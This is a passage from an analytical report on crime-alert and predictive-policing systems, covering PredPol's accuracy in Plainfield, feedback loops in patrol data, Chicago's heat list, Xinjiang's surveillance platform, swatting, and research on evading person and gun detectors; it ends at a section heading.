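Drift monitoring tracks the software's behaviour over time to detect when conditions have changed. The simplest version counts alerts. If Hamburg normally gets 15 a day, random variation will usually leave the daily count between about 7 and 23, so 40 alerts on the first snowy day would be a good reason to check the cameras. But a street festival or a real outbreak of violence could also produce 40 alerts, so a person still has to check the cause.

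Missed fights are much harder to notice this way. Hamburg had eleven relevant incidents in three months. If the software caught only half as many, the expected number would fall to five or six, which would be hard to tell from a quiet season. It would be better to have officers act out the same few scenes in front of every camera, each season and at night, and record how many the software detects. Mannheim's officers already have the scripts. These tests would show whether rain, darkness or a new tree had made a camera less useful, though they cannot replace a count of real incidents.

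A third option is a detector that abstains when it cannot judge a scene, for example because it can find only half of a person's joints. This could remove many false alerts, but the detector would abstain most often in dense crowds and on Saturday nights, when people hide one another most and fights are probably most common. Suppose a camera produces 100 false alerts and 3 true ones a day, and abstaining removes half of the false alerts and one of the true ones. Precision rises only from 2.9 to 3.8 percent. The officers have about half as many alerts to check, but they miss a third of the fights they would otherwise have caught.

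The detector also has to stop issuing alerts when a scene differs too much from its training data. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared several methods for estimating the uncertainty of image classifiers, and found that the estimates became less reliable as the images differed more from the training data. A detector may therefore report high confidence in wrong results in the scenes where it should abstain. A simple rule based on measurable conditions, such as light or the number of people in view, may be safer than the software's own confidence score. The control room would also need a clear message that detection is suspended on that camera, so that someone watches the ordinary picture until the crowd thins out.

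## Predictive policing in Plainfield, Chicago and Xinjiang

Hamburg's software analyzes what people do in front of a camera, while predictive policing software uses records of past events to direct police to a place or a person before anyone has seen a crime. Place-based systems rank small areas by the chance of a crime in the next few hours. Person-based systems rank people by their supposed risk of committing or suffering violence. A forecast includes no image for a reviewer to check, unlike an alert triggered by a chip bag.

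### Forecasting crime like aftershocks

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold the best-known place-based system. Its model comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglars similarly tend to return to streets where they have succeeded. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divide a police district into boxes 150 metres on a side and calculate for each box

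expected crimes per day = μ + sum over past crimes of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from a year of records. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly this effect fades. With invented values of 0.01 for μ, 0.2 for θ and 0.1 for ω, a burglary raises the expected number of crimes from 0.01 to about 0.028 the next day, and after a month it has fallen to 0.011. The software ranks the boxes and maps the top 20 for each shift, and officers patrol them when they have time.

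### What happened to 23,631 predictions

The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found PredPol's crime predictions for dozens of police departments on an unprotected server. To test the predictions, it also needed to know where officers had gone, because a patrol might prevent a crime that the software had predicted. It asked 38 departments for patrol data, but only the one in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, supplied enough.

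The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) covers 23,631 predictions from late February to mid-December 2018 for boxes that no officer visited. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that box during the shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than half a percent, were correct.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) found that 32 of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault were correct (0.6 percent). The software also made 10,141 burglary predictions, but only 8 of the city's 116 reported burglaries happened where and when it had predicted one.

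The half-percent success rate makes the software look worse than it was, because it issued 80 predictions a day while residents and police reported only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period. If each crime could match only one prediction, even a perfect forecaster required to make 80 predictions a day would have been right about 1.4 percent of the time. The fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10 percent. The Markup judged this only slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

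Some of the predictions counted as failures could have matched unreported crimes. Even if those crimes doubled the number of matches, more than 99 percent of the predictions would still have been wrong.

The forecasts seem to have done little harm in Plainfield, because police ignored them. Officers entered 129 predicted boxes during the right shift, but officials said this was a coincidence. None of the five arrests in predicted locations resulted from a forecast. The other 37 departments could not point to an arrest that resulted from one, though officers who stop someone while patrolling a predicted box may not record why they were there. Plainfield's contract cost $36,000 over two years. Captain David Guarino said the money might have been better spent on the department's youth mentoring programme.

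### Trials in Los Angeles, Kent and Shreveport

The Los Angeles experiments produced the best evidence in PredPol's favour. Mohler and P. Jeffrey Brantingham, who co-founded the company, ran them with colleagues, three of whom owned shares in it. Each day in three police divisions, an analyst and the software each drew a map of 20 boxes for every shift, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. In Southwest Division and in Kent, England, the researchers also checked the accuracy of maps that nobody used on patrol.

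The software chose boxes better than the analysts did. In Southwest, 4.7 percent of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars fell in its boxes, compared with 2.1 percent in the analyst's. In Maidstone, a police district in Kent, the figures were 9.8 and 6.8 percent. Precision was low in Southwest too, where the software's 46 successes came from up to 4,680 boxes, or about one in 100. Plainfield's result therefore looks more like the normal performance of this method in a small city than like a broken product.

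Mohler and colleagues also report that crime fell by 7.4 percent at average patrol levels when officers used the software's maps, and that the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect. This claim is much weaker than the one about accuracy, because the researchers estimated the effect from the time officers spent in the boxes, and they randomised the maps but not that time. Officers have more free time on quiet days, so days with more patrol would tend to have less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody.

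A direct comparison of the two kinds of day avoids this problem. Foothill Division had 62 days of each, with published totals of 346 crimes on the software's days and 347 on the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on the software's days and 8.9 on the analyst's. Southwest's totals leave out some shifts, so they are harder to compare. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, a later paper by company founders Brantingham and Mohler with Valasik, acknowledges that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did.

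An independent trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no such advantage. In 2012, police there used their own statistical model to mark city blocks where a property crime was likely in the next month. Three districts sent officers on overtime to those blocks, while three similar districts sent special patrols to places that had just had several crimes. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014), who evaluated the trial for the research institute RAND, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used the forecasts.

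The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because it had only six districts and police did not carry out the plan consistently. Officers' hours fell by more than 60 percent during the trial. In the first four months, property crime in the two districts that made the most effort fell by 35 percent relative to the control districts. The gain disappeared as the effort declined, and the researchers could not tell whether it had come from the forecasts, the extra hours or the tactics.

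The tactics used in the two districts show how a forecast can lead to coercion. Officers looked for people who were breaking local ordinances or seemed suspicious, and stopped them to ask about property crime. They searched people with serious records or outstanding warrants, and arrested some of them. Although the forecasts marked only blocks and did not identify suspects, they determined whose minor offences officers would notice.

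Patrolling hot spots can still reduce crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports a field trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by about a quarter in predicted hot spots that received extra patrols, compared with those that did not. The trial measured the effect of extra patrols, whereas the Shreveport experiment tested whether a forecast finds better places to patrol than a map of recent crimes.

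### How patrols produce their own evidence

The comparison with earthquakes fails because the two kinds of data are collected differently. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that seismographs are everywhere and record a tremor wherever it happens. Police records contain the crimes that people report or officers come across, and officers come across more crime where they spend more time.

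In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls, each of which stands for a recorded crime. Red balls are crimes in an area called North and black balls are crimes in South. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the only patrol to the area of that colour. The patrol finds a crime with probability λ, which is the same in both areas. If it finds one, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

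Let N and S be the numbers of red and black balls. The patrol goes to North with probability N / (N + S), so on an average day

new records in North = λ × N / (N + S)

new records in South = λ × S / (N + S)

Dividing the first line by the second gives N / S, the ratio already in the urn. If North starts with more records, on average it keeps the same share of them. The new data seem to confirm that North has more crime, but they contain no information about which area does.

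The table shows the average result of this process for three ways of choosing where to send the patrol. Each starts with six records in North and four in South, and the patrol finds a crime on half of its shifts.

| Where the patrol goes | Records after 100 shifts (North / South) | Records after 1,000 shifts (North / South) | North's final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each area equally often | 31 / 29 | 256 / 254 | 50% |
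| In proportion to past records | 36 / 24 | 306 / 204 | 60% |
| Always to the area with more records | 56 / 4 | 506 / 4 | 99% |

PredPol's method is closest to the last row, because it ranks boxes and sends officers to the top ones. The original lead of two records could be pure chance, but after 1,000 shifts North has more than 100 times as much recorded crime as South.

Averages don't show how much results under the proportional rule vary from run to run. A few early finds can push the shares either way, and later ones change them less and less. Ensign and colleagues cite a theorem that gives the distribution of the final share. For an urn that starts with six red balls and four black, only about one run in five ends within five percentage points of the correct share, 50 percent.

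When crime rates differ slightly, the proportional rule exaggerates the difference. If patrols find crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second, but the shift is extremely slow. The second area's records grow roughly in proportion to the first area's records raised to the power of 1.1, so from an equal start, the first area's records must grow about 1,000-fold before the second has twice as many. Real software discards old records and ranks areas, both of which speed up the shift.

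### Oakland's drug records

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police data. They chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because a national health survey provides an estimate of drug use that doesn't depend on police. By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

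The algorithm reproduced the existing pattern of policing. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although their estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its data. The algorithm gave increasingly high odds that most of the crime was in the places it had already chosen.

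Ensign and colleagues used the same data to compare two areas of Oakland, the one with the most recorded drug incidents and one picked at random. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the first and 7 in the second, but the estimated number of daily drug crimes was only about a third lower in the second. In their simulation, the urn model ended up sending every patrol to the first area, although crime rates justified sending 61 percent of patrols there.

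These are simulations, and Oakland police never adopted the software. The 20 percent increase is an assumption, though a cautious one if officers are under pressure to make arrests. The health survey is also a better guide to where drug users live than to where police can see them. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum's reply to critics on behalf of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argues that most drug use happens indoors and that the algorithm would reinforce its own choices regardless of where drug crime occurred.

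### Do victims' reports break the loop?

PredPol's strongest reply was that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The company forecast burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes, which police mostly hear about from victims. Victims or witnesses make around 80 percent of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

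That makes the feedback loop much weaker in the data. Suppose North and South have equal crime, and that of every 100 new records, 94 come from residents and 6 from patrols. Residents supply 47 records for each area. If all patrols go to North, it ends up with 53 records and South with 47. The records are only slightly wrong, but software that ranks the areas will keep sending every patrol to North. Residents' reports solve the problem only if police also divide patrols in proportion to the records.

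Reports from the public have biases too. Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often victims in each district go to the police. The predictive software identified too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely report crimes, according to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026). The direction of this bias is uncertain in other countries. The Markup cites American survey figures showing that Black and Latino victims report crimes more often than white victims, but *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites studies from Britain and the United States that found the opposite for most non-white victims.

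Police behaviour can also change how often people call 911. Isaac cites an estimate that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer 911 calls after officers beat Frank Jude. The same software would treat that drop in calls as a drop in crime. He also cites a study in which a 10 percent larger police force was associated with a 1.5 percent higher reporting rate for household thefts, a much smaller effect than the one on drug arrests.

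Brantingham and colleagues looked for bias in the Los Angeles experiments. The racial makeup of those arrested did not differ significantly between days when patrols followed the software and days when they followed the analysts. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, but so did recorded crime there, and arrests per crime were unchanged or lower. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts over several months. It doesn't show that the analysts' patrols were fair, and the experiments were too short to reveal a slow feedback loop.

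Semsar and colleagues compared predictive software with ordinary hot-spot policing over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. The software was more accurate and, on average, less biased, but its bias grew faster. In some runs, both methods sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. The feedback loop thus amplifies whatever imbalance the records contain, and it continues when a department goes back to ordinary crime maps.

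Unequal police presence is well documented outside simulations. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used anonymous smartphone data to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Officers spent 0.36 percent more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, and the gap remained after controlling for crime, income and population density. Police presence statistically explained 57 percent of the higher arrest rate in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. The study does not show that software caused the difference, but software trained on arrests would reproduce it.

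### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If police go to North 90 percent of the time and South 10 percent, the software should ignore 90 percent of the crimes they find in North and 10 percent of those they find in South. If both areas have equal crime, 100 shifts might produce 45 records in North and 5 in South. After the correction, 4.5 records remain for each area. In their simulations of PredPol, the corrected forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the true crime rates.

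The method requires departments to know where officers went and who reported each crime. Plainfield's crime reports did not distinguish crimes discovered by officers from those reported by the public. One of their categories also included ShotSpotter alerts, so an unconfirmed gunshot alert could be in the same records as a burglary. The method also assumes that residents report crime equally often everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if they do not.

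A simpler precaution is to leave out the most distorted data. The Pittsburgh trial used 911 calls and reports of selected crimes, and excluded arrests and drug offences. Mohler has also tested a version of his model that penalises unequal patrols across racial groups, which made it somewhat less accurate. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) takes a newer approach, comparing each area's records with those of similar areas to find places where reporting seems unusual. An unusual result is a reason to investigate, but not an estimate of the missing crimes, because the area may simply be different.

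### Chicago's list of people

In 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel was on the city's Strategic Subject List, which officers called the "heat list". The first version ranked people mainly by their links to homicide victims through shared arrests. The list was partly meant to protect people, since the model estimated their risk of being shot as well as of shooting someone.

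In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood, who had evaluated predictive policing in Shreveport, compared the 426 people on the 2013 list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The programme did not reduce homicides in the city either.

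The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects after a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and few people on the list got much help. Alternatively, the model may have identified people who were more dangerous than those in the comparison group. The study cannot rule this out because it did not randomise the list. Neither explanation supports the claim that the list protected anyone.

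People on the list were at unusually high risk. Three of the 426 were among the city's 405 homicide victims in the following year, a rate nearly 50 times the city average. But homicide is so rare that 99.3 percent of the people on the list were not killed, which is the base-rate problem again. The other 402 victims were not on the list. That level of risk might justify a visit from a social worker, but treating the person as a suspect is much harder to defend.

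A police visit could also put the person in danger. McDaniel told The Verge in 2021 that neighbours who saw police at his house took him for an informant, and that people shot him twice in the following years because of it. His account doesn't show how common such harm was, but the model could not include the effects of the visit in its estimate of his risk.

Police responded to the RAND study by saying they had since improved the model. Later versions gave almost 400,000 people scores of up to 500, using factors such as age at the latest arrest, earlier arrests for violence and previous gunshot injuries. If officers arrested someone because of a high score, the arrest could raise that score further.

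The city's inspector general reviewed the programme in January 2020, after police stopped using it in November 2019. The office found that the scores were unreliable, officers were poorly trained to use them, and access was badly controlled. It also warned that the models could penalise people for arrests that never led to a conviction. RAND had already told the police department that it could not measure any benefit from the early list, but the department kept expanding the system for several years.

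### Xinjiang: when officials must act on every flag

A commander in Chicago could ignore the list, but officials in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China where many Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples live, had far less choice. From 2016 or 2017, police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to collect data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and to flag people for investigation.

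Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used with the platform and reverse-engineered it with help from Cure53, a German security company. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) lists behaviour that the app treated as suspicious, including using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door, seldom talking to neighbours and buying petrol for a car registered to someone else. The app also looked for 51 internet tools, among them WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide a user's browsing.

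The software could be very accurate at finding people who had WhatsApp on their phones and still be useless for finding people who planned violence. Most of the behaviour it flagged was lawful and common, and the authorities published no evidence that this behaviour predicted an attack. More accurate sensors would have found more WhatsApp users without making the software better at identifying people who planned violence.

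In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, a set of leaked Chinese government documents. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in the week of 19 to 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. Together these groups made up about 67 percent of those flagged. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabrications, but several experts who examined them for the ICIJ judged them authentic.

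The remaining third shows that officials did not detain everyone automatically. The app required them to investigate each flagged person, for example by checking the person's phone and asking about relatives abroad, and to report back. It also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. These investigations resembled the human review in Baltimore County, where the safety office could cancel an alert because the picture showed no gun, but their purpose was different. Officials in Xinjiang had to establish that a person was trustworthy, which no photograph or phone search can prove.

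Another leaked bulletin ordered officials to investigate, one by one, about 40,000 users of Zapya, a file-sharing app that lets people exchange religious material without an internet connection. Officials were to send anyone they could not clear of suspicion to the camps, so an unconfirmed flag had the same consequence as a confirmed one.

A reviewer's usefulness depends on what happens to flagged people by default. Suppose that software flags 10,000 people, 10 of whom plan violence. A reviewer who needs evidence before acting might refer 9 of those 10 to police, along with 100 of the others. Now suppose that the software and the investigation stay the same, but the reviewer must prove each person harmless and can do so for only a third of the harmless people. Police then detain about 6,660 harmless people along with the dangerous ones.

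Officials also had good reason not to use what discretion they had. *The New York Times* reported in November 2019, from a separate leak, that the authorities had prosecuted Wang Yongzhi, a county leader who had released more than 7,000 people from camps. An official who cleared someone risked punishment if the decision later looked wrong, while nobody was punished for detaining a harmless person. Vendors and reviewers of gun-detection software face a much milder version of this imbalance.

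Software was only one cause of the mass detention. Party leaders had decided on the campaign, and officials also detained people because of local quotas, old records and neighbours' reports. The platform supplied names quickly and gave each arrest an apparently technical reason. In December 2020 Human Rights Watch described a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in the region. One woman, whose sister lived abroad, was on it because a foreign number had called her four times in a month.

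### Withdrawals and new programmes

American police interest in predictive policing peaked about a decade ago. In a 2014 survey by the Police Executive Research Forum, 38 percent of departments said they already used it, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. Richmond and Milpitas in California soon dropped PredPol, and Kent police in England ended their PredPol contract in 2018 after five years. Los Angeles stopped using it in 2020, and Santa Cruz, the company's home city, banned predictive policing the same year.

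Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and moved its customers to ResourceRouter, a patrol-planning product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. It had already bought HunchLab, another forecasting product, in 2018. A department can still get gunshot alerts and patrol guidance from the same supplier, though the name "predictive policing" has largely disappeared from the sales material.

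Predictive policing is expanding in Britain. Amnesty International found in February 2025 that 32 police forces had used software to predict crime by area and 11 had used it to assess individuals. That April, the campaign group Statewatch revealed a Ministry of Justice project to predict which people known to the authorities might commit murder. The ministry said the work was for research only. The EU has banned some predictions about individuals since February 2025.

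In August 2025 the British government announced an initial £4 million investment in a crime map of England and Wales, which it wants working by 2030. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders, so it would mix forecasts about places with forecasts about people. If a street scores highly because a former prisoner lives there, officers will in effect be patrolling around that person's home, even though the map shows only a street.

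## Provoked, flooded and evaded alerts

Most of the failures described so far were unintentional, but people can also game an alert system. Someone can provoke an alert about another person to make police confront that person, or flood the system with alerts until reviewers and officers stop reacting. Someone with a weapon can evade detection. Agencies and vendors can choose labels or measures that make the system look better than it is.

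There are few field records of people provoking automated alerts. In the clearest case, a student hacked a listening device at his school and faked gunshot alerts. Hoax emergency calls have a much longer record and work for the same reason, because officers have to act on reports they cannot check.

### Hoax calls that brought armed police

"Swatting" means reporting a fictitious shooting, bomb or hostage-taking to send armed police to someone's address. The name comes from SWAT teams, the tactical units of American police. In December 2017 Tyler Barriss called Wichita, Kansas, from Los Angeles and claimed that he had shot his father and was holding relatives at gunpoint. He gave an address that had come up in a quarrel between two video game players, neither of whom lived there. Andrew Finch, an unarmed man who lived at the address, opened the front door and an officer shot him dead. In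 2020 Mark Herring, a 60-year-old in Tennessee, died of a heart attack after officers responded with guns drawn to a hoax call about his home.

Most hoaxes do not kill anyone, but they can come close. *Baytown couple traumatized from second swatting incident this year* (Wallace, 2026) describes video of armed officers trying to kick in a Texas couple's door before one of the couple came out and got on the ground. Police in Twin Falls, Idaho, searched a school of about 1,200 students three times and found nothing (NPR, 2023).

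The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) gives the best recent count. The alliance belongs to Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to emergency centres. Of 766 centres that answered its survey with APCO, a professional association, 641 had handled at least one swatting incident in the past year and 68 had handled more than ten. Another 60 respondents could not track the number. Adding up the lowest number in each answer gives about 1,800 incidents. Centres with a hoax to report were probably more likely to answer, so the national share may be lower.

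### What dispatch centres and investigators changed

Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency still follows the basic rule that dispatch centres should treat any call as legitimate until proven otherwise (CISA, 2024). This is hard to avoid, because American centres receive about 600,000 calls a day (WGBH, 2018) and people may die if a dispatcher dismisses a real shooting.

Dispatchers now have lists of warning signs for hoax calls. The FBI points to callers who use a non-emergency line, cannot answer detailed questions or mispronounce local names. Another sign is that only one person reports the incident, since a real shooting in a public building usually brings many calls. The FBI advises people to weigh these signs together.

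Synthetic voices make some of the signs less useful. Vice linked several real incidents to Torswats, an online account that sold swatting calls made with a computer-generated voice. In the alliance's survey, 262 respondents said they had heard voices they believed were AI-generated, often because the voices sounded flat or robotic. Better synthetic voices will not have that flaw. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that hoaxers also use synthetic sound effects.

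An honest caller can also pass on a fake threat. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) reports that a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, called 911 because she thought she had heard her mother's voice during a threatening call from her mother's number. Police tracked the phone and pulled over a car before learning that the call was a scam. Questioning the woman could not have exposed her as a hoaxer, because she believed what she reported. The principal at Kenwood also sincerely reported a gun that was not there.

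Some centres try to check with people at the site. The alliance recommends arranging contacts in advance with school administrators and security managers, who can say what is happening in the building. Seattle police let residents who fear a hoax register their address, so that dispatchers can warn officers. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, advises sending responders to a doubtful call and telling them clearly about the doubts. This causes no delay, unlike holding officers back until someone has checked.

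The FBI set up a national swatting database in 2023, Good Morning America reported. Only 152 of the 766 respondents told the alliance that they report incidents to the FBI, and 277 said that no central body tracks their data. Many centres have no written procedure for swatting calls. The survey did not measure whether procedures or training led officers to draw their guns less often, so that benefit is plausible but not shown.

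### How far the parallel goes

Swatting is much easier than provoking a camera alert. A swatter can choose any address from anywhere in the world, but to provoke a camera alert, someone normally has to put an object or a person in front of the camera, which creates a recording that may expose the trick. A reviewer can also check the picture, whereas a dispatcher has only the caller's word.

They matter less if the hoaxer gets into the system itself. The hoaxer could then send a forged alert from anywhere, with a precise location and the authority of a security product, and there would be no caller to question. The student's fake gunshots are evidence that this can happen, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it does.

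The best sign of a hoax call, that nobody else calls about the same incident, is nearly useless for automated alerts. Vendors sell detectors because they can raise an alarm before anyone calls. In Durham, residents called 911 about only 21 percent of ShotSpotter alerts, so a dispatcher who distrusted every alert without a matching call would distrust about four in five, including much real gunfire. Checking with someone on the spot works much better for automated alerts. A call to Lawton Chiles Middle School could have revealed that the boy was holding a clarinet, whether he held it like a rifle by accident or because another student had talked him into it.

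### Hiding from software that finds people

Much of the research on evasion concerns software that finds people in images. A printed pattern can lower the software's confidence that its wearer is a person, even though a human can easily see the wearer. Simen Thys and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a printed board. Researchers have since moved to clothing, which covers more of the body.

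Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, filmed two actors in a patterned shirt and trousers as they turned in a circle. The software missed the wearer in nearly all the images without a defence, and in well over half with each of nine published defences. The pattern worked from many angles, but the researchers had designed it against a known detector and several of the defended versions, and a stranger in front of a commercial camera would rarely know so much about the software.

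Printed patterns that hide people from detection software work less well at a distance and in bright light. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 540 phone images of 30 such patterns, taken at up to nine metres and in five levels of light. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the software's score for finding people rose from 60 at close range to 85 at nine metres. Brighter light also improved detection. Defences against the patterns did worst when the pattern faced the camera almost directly, and patterns designed with knowledge of a defence got past many of them. One defence sometimes mistook people for patterns and removed them from the image, which could itself cause the software to miss them.

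Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how much the view affects a single fixed pattern's ability to make an image classifier name the wrong object. They attached printed patterns to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each about 305 times.

| Distance | Angle from straight ahead | Share of photographs in which the pattern worked |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% |
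| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 61% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 67% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 25% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20% |
| All views | All angles | 45% |

A sharp angle does not always defeat a pattern, as the 67 percent result shows. The usual laboratory shortcut, pasting the pattern into an image by computer, predicted 60 percent success at close range and sharp angles, where the real pattern almost never worked. Computer-only tests can therefore greatly overstate the danger. In a separate test on computer reconstructions of real scenes, two detectors reacted differently to the same changes of view.

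If a pattern fooled each of a station's three cameras 45 percent of the time, independently, it would fool all three at once only about 9 percent of the time. But cameras with the same software and a similar view would not fail independently, and these experiments evaluated one view at a time. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) stress that a system that follows people over time may recover from a miss in one frame. They also review attacks that confuse the tracking and others that create "ghost" objects, which could flood operators with false detections.

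### Guns and gunshots

Gun detectors can miss drawn weapons even when nobody is trying to evade detection. In August 2022, the Escondido Union School District in California tested Omnilert's software with officers carrying weapons outside a school. According to the district's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022*, one car-park camera raised no alert when an officer drew his weapon and held it up well within the advertised range. The test began at 6 a.m., so poor light may have contributed, and the software has probably changed since.

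Developers' own tests look much better. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that a detector found 90.2 percent of the weapons in 2,191 images that were new to it, and that 94.3 percent of its detections were correct. But about four in five of those images contained a weapon, so precision would be far lower on a real street. The images also did not test deliberate evasion.

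In laboratory tests described in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) altered recordings so that two detectors of everyday sounds reported events that had not occurred or missed events that had. Most attempts succeeded, usually without changing the rest of the detectors' output. But the researchers had full access to the models and changed the audio files directly, so their results do not show that a sound played in a street would have the same effect after passing through air, traffic noise and a microphone.

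In an older experiment that needed no special access, Singh, Zhuang and Pawani (2021), in *Data Collection, Modeling, and Classification for Gunshot and Gunshot-like Audio Events*, tested a sound classifier on popping plastic bags, and it labelled 75 percent of them as gunshots. After they trained a model on such pops, it mislabelled only 2 of 57, but it also missed 4 of 43 gunshots. Developers can reduce false alarms from a lookalike sound this way, but they have to think of the sound first. A bag pop would probably not trigger ShotSpotter, which needs several distant sensors to pick up a sound, but it might trigger a detector that relies on a single microphone in a school corridor.

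### What people have done outside the laboratory

None of these experiments involved a criminal, a working police system or an officer responding to a call. Most field evidence of evasion concerns ordinary concealment, as with the hidden gun at Antioch High School. A person who can hide a gun under a coat has little reason to wear a strange pattern, which may well attract guards' attention.

The field evidence of flooding is also indirect. The incidents in Cannes and at Hempfield Area High School show that too many alerts can overwhelm staff, through the cry-wolf effect or lack of time, but not that anyone has flooded a detector deliberately. Phone hoaxers have shown that one person can produce a flood of false reports. NPR (2022) traced calls from one internet phone number to 125 places, with some calls only seconds apart.

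### Figures that flatter the system

Vendors and police can game an alert system's performance figures without a technical attack. New York's contract formula for ShotSpotter rewarded extra alerts, whether or not anyone had fired a gun. In Hamburg, police could classify a false alarm about a kick as "technically relevant". ShotSpotter's analysts have also changed labels after the event, reclassifying sounds as gunshots. Not every such choice is dishonest, and outsiders can rarely prove intent, but the resulting figures can mislead buyers either way.

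In a brochure filed with Iowa's legislature, ZeroEyes promised human checks "to ensure no false alerts". The clarinet alert in Oviedo passed those checks, and the company denied that it was an error. If alerts like that don't count as errors, ZeroEyes can easily claim to have kept its promise. In another text, the company cites more than 1,000 "real-world dispatches", a figure that counts every dispatch, whatever officers find when they arrive.

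Vendors can also try to keep weaknesses out of the public record. According to IPVM's *Evolv And PatriotOne Compete As NCS4 Says "Transparency Is a Priority"*, Evolv's scanner flagged certain Chromebook laptops as weapons, and the company urged IPVM not to report on such weaknesses. A list of what a scanner misses would help someone carrying a weapon, which is a real argument for secrecy. That argument is much weaker for false alarms, because a school that knows laptops set off the scanner can plan for it, while an attacker learns almost nothing useful.

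The Federal Trade Commission's settlement with Evolv barred the company from making unsupported claims about its scanners and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Outside enforcement like this is probably the best protection against inflated figures, because the agency that bought a system and the vendor that sold it both have an interest in defending it.

### Why a more sensitive detector is easier to provoke

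Suppose a detector's alert threshold is 0.8, a visible gun normally scores 0.9, and a partly disguised gun scores 0.6. The operator can catch the disguised gun by lowering the threshold to 0.6. But someone trying to provoke a false alert with a harmless object that scores 0.4 then has to raise its score by only 0.2, instead of 0.4. Harmless objects that score between 0.6 and 0.8 will also cause alerts, even when nobody is trying to provoke one.

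Requiring several detections in a row before an alert makes evasion easier. If software spots a gun in each frame with a probability of 0.9, and frames are independent, it spots the gun in all five of five frames 59 percent of the time. An evader who lowers the per-frame probability to 0.6 cuts this to 8 percent. If one detection in five frames were enough, the software would still detect the evader's gun 99 percent of the time, but a blurred umbrella mistaken for a gun in a single frame could also raise the alarm.

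Better software, unlike a change of threshold, can improve both sides of this trade-off at once, for instance by learning to distinguish popping bags from gunshots.

### Defences and their limits

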